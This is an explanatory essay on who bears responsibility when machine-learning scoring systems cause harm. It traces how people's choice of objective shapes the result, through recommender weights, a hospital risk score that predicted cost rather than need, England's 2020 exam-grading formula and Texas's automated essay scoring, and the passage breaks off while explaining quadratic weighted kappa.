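# Who is responsible for what AI systems produce when people set their objectives

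## How a chosen objective becomes an output

Recommender systems, search engines, automated graders and screening tools sort things or people by giving each one a score. A recommender picks the posts, videos or products that a person sees. A search engine ranks pages for a query, a grader marks essays or exams, and a screening tool scores job applicants, borrowers or patients so that an organisation can choose among them. Most of these systems now use machine learning, which means that engineers fit a statistical model to past examples instead of writing the scoring rules by hand.

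Every such system has an objective, the quantity its builders set it to predict or maximise, such as clicks, cost or agreement with human markers. People usually choose the objective long before the system produces a particular ranking, grade or rejection. So when an output does harm, working out who is responsible means tracing earlier decisions that different people made at different times, often in different organisations.

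### From a goal to a proxy

The series starts with a goal in ordinary words, such as lending to creditworthy people or hiring good staff. Databases don't record either quality directly, so someone picks a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place. Researchers call this step problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of replacing "creditworthiness" with the probability of missing a loan payment. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff, finds that quality hard to measure, and settles for the applicants with the highest predicted sales.

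The usual objective for a recommender is engagement, meaning the recorded behaviour of users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds to maximise session length, interaction and return visits because these measure attention that they can sell to advertisers. For a search ranker, the objective is relevance to the query, which designers typically estimate from paid judges' ratings and earlier searchers' clicks. For an essay grader, it is agreement with human markers, and for a screening tool, it is accurate prediction of a recorded event, such as a missed payment or a sale.

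Engineers next train the model on many past cases, each with its known features and the recorded value of the proxy. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the records. Nothing in this process refers back to the goal. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, a common proxy for crime even though arrest records are a racially skewed measure of it. A model fitted to those records reproduces the skew. Engineers usually test the model on more records of the same kind, so the tests measure only how well it predicts arrests and cannot expose its mistakes about crime.

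One person rarely chooses the proxy alone. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 inside the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp's project manager asked for better "leads", and the business team decided that a good lead was a person whom a given dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the data scientists had too little training data. The teams turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had these for about a tenth of its leads, as rough ranges. Market analysis and some word of mouth in the trade suggested that approval became much likelier above 500, and the teams came to define a good lead as a person with a credit score over 500.

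Too many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the model's accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, so the company halted the project. Each step had a sensible reason, but together the steps would have separated people at 490 from people at 510, which nobody had proposed when the manager asked for better leads.

### Weights and a threshold

Many systems make several predictions at once and then combine them. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024), a paper on ranking methods that uses LinkedIn's feed as its example, describes a formula that merges separate predictions for clicks, likes, comments, shares and skips into one score. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) explain in *Choosing the Right Weights* that the usual formula is a weighted sum, which multiplies each predicted probability by a number that sets how much that behaviour counts, then adds up the results.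 X also describes the score behind its "For You" feed as a weighted sum.

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Three posts could go at the top of one user's feed: a teaser headline, a political quarrel and a long explainer. The model predicts how likely she is to click on each post, to comment on it, and to answer yes if a survey asks whether it was worth her time. The last three columns give each post's total score when one behaviour has a weight of 10 and the other two have a weight of 1.

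| Post | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score, clicks × 10 | Score, comments × 10 | Score, "worth my time" × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.15 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Quarrel | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 2.10 |
| Explainer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.65 | 1.30 | 6.25 |

The teaser's score of 6.15, for instance, is 10 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10. With the same predictions, the teaser ranks first if clicks are weighted heavily, the quarrel if comments are, and the explainer if the survey answer is. Even a small change in a weight can change which item ranks first. With clicks and comments both weighted at 1, the teaser leads when the survey answer's weight is below 0.8, and the explainer leads when it is above 0.8.

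The app can also use a threshold, a score above or below which something happens to a person. If it sends a phone notification for every post that scores more than 3, the click-heavy weights produce two notifications, for the teaser and the quarrel. The comment-heavy weights produce one, for the quarrel, and the survey-heavy weights produce one, for the explainer. In a hiring tool, a similar threshold could determine who gets an interview.

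No one in this example chose the order. Whoever set the weights had never seen the three posts, and the same weights would produce a different order for another user with different probabilities. The result is hardly an accident, though, because anyone who multiplies the weight on comments by ten can expect posts that start arguments to rank higher, even without knowing which posts.

Milli and colleagues report that employees usually choose the weights used on real platforms, based on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that platforms also change the weights often.

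Milli and colleagues also worked out which weights would be best for the user, in a model with one user and two competing items, one of which she would value more on reflection. If the items' producers do not try to game the ranking, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its predictions. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely she is to perform the behaviour on the better item than on the worse one. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the engineers had trained on different data. If a survey answer were five times as faithful as a click, but its prediction had ten times the variance, it should get half the click's weight.

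This gives a company a defensible reason to rely more on clicks, which it records in bulk, than on survey answers, which are scarce. But people still have to make a choice, because the formula yields weights only after someone has decided whose benefit counts. If the aim is the welfare of the producers, the weights also depend on how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, since producers spend effort drawing out whatever behaviour the weights reward.

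### Who makes which choice

The designer is the person or company that builds the system and decides what it optimises. Designers choose the training data, the proxy and the type of model, and often the weights. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, a hospital or a benefits office. It sets the criteria and the threshold, and decides whether to use such a system at all. For a social media feed, one company is both designer and operator. A reviewer works for the operator, sees an output and can accept or override it.

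The user scrolls, clicks or types a query, and may be able to adjust a few settings. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) warn in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that such settings can shift responsibility onto users who have control only in name, because they cannot manage everything needed to protect their own interests. The affected person comes last, and is the person the system's output is about. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never have used the system or known it existed.

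Designers settle in advance how an automated system will decide, but they rarely see how its decisions affect individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The reviewer sees the individual case, but often can't see the proxy or the weights. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) describes civil servants who depend on a system for the knowledge they would need to contradict it. Such an official can override the system, but she has no reason of her own to give for doing so.

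Sattlegger and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their case. A self-learning system scored applications for fraud risk using several dozen indicators, including income and citizenship. Families had to pay back tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned. Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that designers must build a system that not only works but also lets the officials who use it do their own duty. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to see what a reviewer adds if the designer has not met it.

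### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about AI often switch between different meanings of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. To tell them apart, suppose the company in the example above chooses the comment-heavy weights, the quarrel goes to the top of many feeds, and a stranger named in the post receives threats.

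One way to be responsible for a result is to be a cause of it, and a result can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The employee who raised the weight on comments may well pass this test, as may the author of the post, the people who sent the threats, and the software. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but they attribute no other kind of responsibility to it because, they argue, it cannot choose not to act as it does.

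Responsibility in the forward-looking sense means holding a role with duties. Someone at the company may have the job of checking each change of weights for likely harm, and the law may impose other duties. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. An engineer ordered to ship on Friday and to make sure the product is safe may be unable to do both.

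A person deserves blame for an outcome if she helped cause it, had control over what she did, could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or of the ordinary care people owe one another.

Lawyers call owing compensation *liability*. In negligence, the most common route in English-speaking legal systems, the injured person has to show that the other side owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Other rules require no fault from the party that pays. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect it took every care to avoid, and an employer can owe money for the wrongs of its staff. A company may therefore have to pay when nobody there deserves blame. Someone can also behave badly and cause harm for which the law offers no remedy.

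Blame is the sense of responsibility that causes most of the philosophical trouble, because it requires control and knowledge. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces these conditions to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which requires that an action originate in the agent and that the agent not be ignorant of what he is doing. The employee who set the weights controlled them but not the order of the posts, and she knew nothing of this quarrel or this stranger. Whether that excuses her depends on how specific her knowledge had to be. If blame requires foreseeing the particular harm, almost nobody who sets an objective will deserve it. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, much depends on what she had already learned from the company's tests and complaints. The second reading fits everyday practice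 better, since a driver who speeds past a school can be blamed for hitting a child without having known which child would step out. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions.

People often blame and punish whoever was closest to a failure. Porter and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Despite well-documented engineering failures, prosecutors did not charge the company, and she alone was held criminally liable. This is called a "moral crumple zone" because the closest human takes the blame for a failure in the wider system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who signs off on a score is in much the same position.

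### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of finding the right person to hold responsible is older than machine learning. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, hierarchical and collective responsibility (roughly, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together). He preferred to ask what each official had caused and how willingly they had acted, and to judge each excuse on its merits.

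In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her analysis. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, the program relies on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. The most visible cause of a mishap is therefore often far from the decision that mattered. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, explains that, on her account, the designer is typically the one at fault, while the machine's user is typically the one who directly causes the harm.

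Machine learning lengthens the chain of people between an objective and an output. Cooper and colleagues describe who is involved at each stage, from the people who formulate the problem to those who choose a model, train it, compare versions and monitor the one in use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and many people worked on that model too. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing harms through these borrowed components a technical challenge that people can meet.

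Thompson's approach suits the problem better than a search for one culprit, because the decisions can be separated even when they produce a single outcome. One person can answer for choosing comments as a proxy for interest, another for the weight of 10, and a manager for ignoring the complaints. This requires a record of who decided what, and when. Coeckelbergh warns that without one there may be no way to attribute responsibility. The story of CarCorp's threshold of 500 is known because a researcher was working on the team and had more than fifty interviews and four hundred pages of notes.

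## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Outsiders seldom learn what a commercial system optimises, but researchers did for a tool that American hospitals use to decide which patients get extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, as well as medical records showing how ill the patients were. They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and traced the difference to what the designer had chosen to predict.

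The tool picks candidates for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need.

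Tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product they studied, but the magazine Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* names Optum, part of UnitedHealth, as the developer.

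### The same score, but worse health

The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The software scored each patient every year using the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically became candidates for enrolment in the hospital's programme. The doctors of patients above the 55th percentile received background information and a request to consider the programme for them.

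Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measures need equally well for both groups, those patients should be equally ill on average. In symbols, the test is whether E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White], where *R* is the score and *H* is health in the year the score is about.

The tool failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research on diabetes suggests that the gap in blood sugar alone would mean a 30% difference in death rates.

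The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the share of the selected group that was Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These figures describe who makes up the group. They do not mean that 46.5% of Black patients would get a place.)

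### Why an accurate model was biased

The designer had left race out of the inputs, which were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. The problem was the objective, which the researchers call the label. The tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year, used as a proxy for those needs.

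The model's scores were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the scores only against spending would have found little sign of racial bias.

But spending differed by race among equally ill patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions but only 12% higher costs.

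An accurate prediction of cost can be a biased measure of need. Suppose that a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A model that predicts $8,000 for one patient of each race may be exactly right about both, yet the White patient has four conditions and the Black patient has five. Making the model more accurate would not help, because even a perfect prediction of cost would give these two patients the same score.

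Obermeyer and colleagues give two broad explanations for the lower spending on Black patients. Poorer patients have trouble getting care even when insured, because of transport, work or child care. Race also has a more direct effect, through patients' dealings with doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Spending on Black patients was also lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

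### Changing only the label

The clearest evidence that the objective caused the bias comes from an experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers held back a third of the data for testing, and the table describes the patients in that group whom each model put at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

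| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group selected. This group accounted for less of total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2% against 18.7%). A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by making the change. An insurer that wants to find its most expensive members might still prefer to predict cost.

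Even the best of these models falls well short of the simulated 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health during the year, which no model can know in advance. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, so this label may understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its national data on 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the model's label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the model. In a test on stored data, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study was published, the researchers were working unpaid with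 the company and hoped to get the improvements into a future version of the product. They also offered other developers free help, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how, in the same care programmes, the choice of inputs also affects which patients a model identifies when its label is biased.

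### Designer, hospital and doctors

The designer had respectable reasons for choosing cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from them. Predicting cost was also standard practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

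But custom is a weak excuse here. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. People could therefore predict what kind of error a cost label would produce without foreseeing any particular patient's score. The manufacturer also had the data to check, as it showed when it repeated the analysis, and it was in the best position to change the label.

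The hospital bought the tool and ran the programme. It held the medical records that eventually exposed the problem, so it could have made the same comparison if someone there had thought to question the score. It had less power to fix the bias. The simulation increased the proportion of Black patients at every threshold above the 50th percentile, so moving the cutoff within that range would not have removed the bias. Switching to another product might not have helped either, because cost prediction was so common.

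Doctors had the most direct chance to correct individual cases, but they used it very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same score bands, 26.9% would have been Black. Doctors were not responsible for all of this shortfall, because enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulation leaves out, such as which practice a patient attended.

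The doctors also had little reason to be suspicious of the scores. The tool was meant to find patients with complex needs, so a lower score looked like a sign of better health. Patients below the 55th percentile never came to them for review.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the failure reflects gaps in knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect cost as a proxy for need, compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. This explanation is plausible for the clinicians but less convincing for the designer. The designer had the data to check the proxy, and better training would not remove its commercial reason to predict cost.

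### New York's letter and the federal rule

New York regulators reacted almost at once. On 25 October 2019, the state's superintendent of financial services, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their demand that the company either show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

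Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* describes the letter as the first step in an investigation and reports the regulators' view that state law forbids insurers to rely on, produce or advance a discriminatory algorithm. Because UnitedHealth was an insurer as well as the designer's parent company, the regulators had a way to act against the business that had chosen cost as what the score would predict. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that in July 2024 the same financial regulator told insurers they would be responsible for biased underwriting or pricing decisions that came from outside tools.

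The main federal rule puts the duty on the operator. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Manatt notes in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* that, for HHS, these include screening and risk assessment tools, which would cover a care management score.

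eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online text of the federal code, sets out what hospitals and other covered organisations must do. They may not discriminate through their use of such tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they identify, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. A company that only sells software to hospitals generally falls outside the rule.

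The duty to identify risky tools is poorly suited to the 2019 case because it depends on a tool's inputs, and the bias came from the label, which was cost. A hospital would have had to flag the score, but only because its inputs included age and sex. If the designer had also removed both of those, the duty would no longer have applied, even though the model could still have understated Black patients' needs. The general ban would still have applied, but a hospital can hardly comply with it unless someone checks what the tool predicts.

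Hospitals depend on developers for that kind of information, and the federal government has been easing its demands on them. In October 2026, it dropped 14 of its 60 criteria for certifying health software and revised another seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but not its section on decision tools. The rest of the rule remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). On 1 June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

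The following month, on 23 July, HHS (2026) announced a change that may matter more, the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate-impact liability is liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

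The Section 1557 rule's ban on race discrimination and the means of enforcing it come from Title VI. A hospital using a tool like the one in the 2019 study could now argue that it has broken no federal rule, because the designer left race out of the inputs and no one intended the result.

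## Exam grades set by formula and essays marked by machine

Researchers needed rare access to show that the hospital tool predicted cost. When England replaced its school exams with a formula in 2020, a government minister stated the objective in a published letter, but people still disagreed bitterly about who was to blame.

In March 2020 the government closed schools because of the coronavirus pandemic and cancelled that summer's GCSEs and A levels. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities use A levels to choose students. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, wrote to the chief regulator of Ofqual, the exams regulator. In his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), he asked for calculated results based on schools' judgements of their pupils, along with other evidence. Ofqual was also to ensure, as far as possible,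 that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Pupils could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or applied the process wrongly, and those who thought they would have done better in an exam could sit one later.

Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have "due regard" to the direction, and opened a consultation. A target for the distribution limits how many pupils in the country get each grade, but Ofqual still had to work out which pupils would get them.

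### From a distribution to a pupil's grade

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual's interim report on that summer, explains that research had suggested teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades, and that their predictions tend to be generous.

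Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That is a reasonable way to judge one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in the exam, and nobody can say beforehand which ones. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

For most classes, therefore, Ofqual used the teachers' ranking and left out their grades. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's past results, then gave out those grades in rank order. For one subject at one school, the core formula is:

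*P*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *r* (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

- *P*ₖ is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get grade *k* or better.
- *c*ₖ is the share of the school's pupils who got grade *k* or better in recent years (three years for A levels).
- *q*ₖ is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade *k* or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier exam results.
- *p*ₖ is the same calculation for the school's pupils in those recent years.
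- *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier exam results Ofqual could trace, either this year or in the recent years, whichever is lower.

To calculate *q* and *p* for A levels, Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten equal groups by their average GCSE score and looked at how each group had done in the subject. In the report's example, 78.6% of the top group got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth group. The difference between *q* and *p* showed whether a school's current class was stronger than its earlier ones, and Ofqual adjusted the school's past results up or down accordingly.

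Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking A-level history this year and had 60 over the previous three years. Ofqual can trace GCSE results for 18 of the 20, and for a higher proportion of the 60, so *r* is 0.9. The figures below are invented, and the pupils are numbered from 1 (the strongest) to 20.

| Grade | *c* | *p* | *q* | *P* | Pupils with this grade or better | Who gets it from the formula | Who got it from their teachers |
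|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 6% | 8% | 6.8% | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| A | 20% | 22% | 27% | 24.5% | 5 | 2–5 | 3–7 |
| B | 50% | 48% | 54% | 55.4% | 11 | 6–11 | 8–13 |
| C | 80% | 76% | 81% | 84.5% | 17 | 12–17 | 14–18 |
| D | 95% | 92% | 94% | 96.8% | 19 | 18–19 | 19–20 |
| E | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 20 | 20 | none |

For an A or better, the calculation is 20 + 0.9 × (27 − 22) = 24.5%, or 4.9 pupils out of 20, which rounds to five. One of them has the A*, so pupils 2 to 5 get As. Pupil 6, whose teacher expected an A, gets a B. Seven of the 20 get a lower grade than their teachers gave them, and none gets a higher one.

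Nothing about pupil 6's history work affected her grade except her rank. Her GCSE results counted only as part of the class's results. Pupil 20 got an E largely because three of the school's 60 earlier pupils did. If none of those 60 had got an A*, pupil 1 could have got one at this stage only if the class's GCSE results were enough better than earlier years' to raise the predicted share of A*s to 2.5%, or half a pupil.

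A final step could change some of these grades. The exam boards used the rankings to give each pupil a notional mark, on a scale with 100 marks for each grade. They then set national grade boundaries so that the overall results were close to the prediction for the whole country.

### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry (*n*₁) and the total entry in the earlier years (*n*₂), which is 1 ÷ (0.5/*n*₁ + 0.5/*n*₂). For the history class, with 20 pupils this year and 60 in the earlier years, the harmonic mean is 30.

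Ofqual chose between the formula and the teachers' grades using the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in the class and the number of earlier pupils. It used only the formula when this mean was above 15, only the teachers' grades when it was below 5, and a blend of the two distributions in between. For example, a class of 6 with 18 earlier pupils has a harmonic mean of 9, so 60% of its distribution came from the teachers' grades and 40% from the formula.

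Because teachers' grades were generally generous, this exception helped pupils in small classes. Ofqual had simulated the effect on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would put 30% of pupils one grade too high. In the simulation, the exception raised the share of A* grades by only 0.57 percentage points across all A levels, but by 7.8 points in Latin and 12.8 in classical Greek. Fee-charging schools are more likely to have small classes, and their share of top grades rose faster than state schools' share did.

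Ofqual could have kept the national total on target by lowering grades in larger classes. It decided against this because pupils in those classes would have been marked down to offset the generous grades given to others. Nobody set out to favour private schools, but Ofqual knew in advance which subjects would gain.

### Results day and the reversal

A-level results came out on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised about 2%. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and that the share of grades at A or above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019, so pupils as a group had done slightly better than in a normal year.

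Ofqual had tested the formula by using it to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the pupil's actual result. But a pupil who needed an A for university could still lose the place if the formula gave a B. Ofqual responded that ordinary marking is imprecise too. The formula's chance of predicting the exact grade was in roughly the same range as an examiner's chance of awarding the grade a senior examiner would have given.

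The formula was probably less accurate in 2020 than that comparison suggests, because the test relied on pupils being ranked correctly, and the 2020 rankings were teachers' estimates. A pupil who doubts an examiner's mark can also ask someone else to read her paper, but pupils in 2020 could not, because they had not sat exams.

The figures in Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) are mixed on whether the process singled out poorer pupils, as many critics thought it had. Ofqual divided pupils into three groups by a measure of deprivation and compared the grades their teachers gave them with their final grades.

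| Share of A-level entries | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or better, most deprived third | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| A or better, least deprived third | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% |
| C or better, most deprived third | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| C or better, least deprived third | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

Between the teachers' grades and the final grades, the share of pupils with an A or better fell slightly more among the least deprived. The share with a C or better fell more among the most deprived, by 10.4 percentage points against 8.3. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, partly because earlier research had found that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades by more. Still, the teachers' grades would have narrowed the gap between the two groups at C or better from 7.7 points in 2019 to 4.3, while the final grades narrowed it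 only to 6.4. A process designed to reproduce earlier results will also reproduce most of the inequality in them.

Pupils protested, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way and agreed to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Stacey (2020), who had by then taken over as head of Ofqual, reports in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the share of A and A* grades rose by 13 percentage points in the end.

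### Who took the blame

Ofqual had published a fixed formula with a worked example, and the four exam boards applied it under rules that Ofqual had written. On 26 August the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase wrongly suggests that the program had changed in a way its makers did not intend.

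Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, had resigned the day before Johnson's speech. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, lost his post on the day of the speech, and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, left at the end of the year. Williamson remained education secretary until September 2021.

On 2 September 2020, Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had decided to cancel them. He also acknowledged that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades.

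Whether the formula failed depends on which of Williamson's aims it is judged by. It came close to the distribution he had asked for, and most of the excess over it came from the exception for small classes. But his March letter had also asked for results based on schools' judgements of their pupils' ability. In a further direction to Ofqual on results day, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (2020), he wrote that his overriding priority had been for pupils to receive "grades that reflected the work they had put in", which a formula built on former pupils' results could not provide.

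These aims conflicted once the teachers' grades added up to more than the target allowed. Williamson's phrase "as far as is possible" gave Ofqual some discretion, which it used for small classes, but otherwise it put the distribution first. So Williamson was responsible for setting a target that could only be met by lowering many pupils' grades, and Ofqual for choosing to base the reductions on their schools' past results. Blaming the algorithm meant that nobody had to defend either decision. The exam boards had very little choice.

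### Essays marked to match a human

Software that marks essays uses pupils' own writing, which the 2020 formula did not. But the software's objective, agreement with human markers, is still only a proxy for how well a pupil writes.

Texas uses this kind of software on a large scale for its STAAR state tests. The state redesigned the tests in 2023, and they now include six to seven times as many questions that need a written answer. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, to train its scoring engine, the Texas Education Agency had collected 3,000 answers that had been through two rounds of human scoring. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* put the possible saving at more than $20 million a year.

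Testing companies use several measures of agreement between human and machine marks. The simplest is exact agreement, the percentage of essays that get the same mark from both. Another, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 − *D*/*E*, where *D* is the average squared difference between the two sets of marks and *E* is what that average would be if the machine's marks were shuffled among the essays at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

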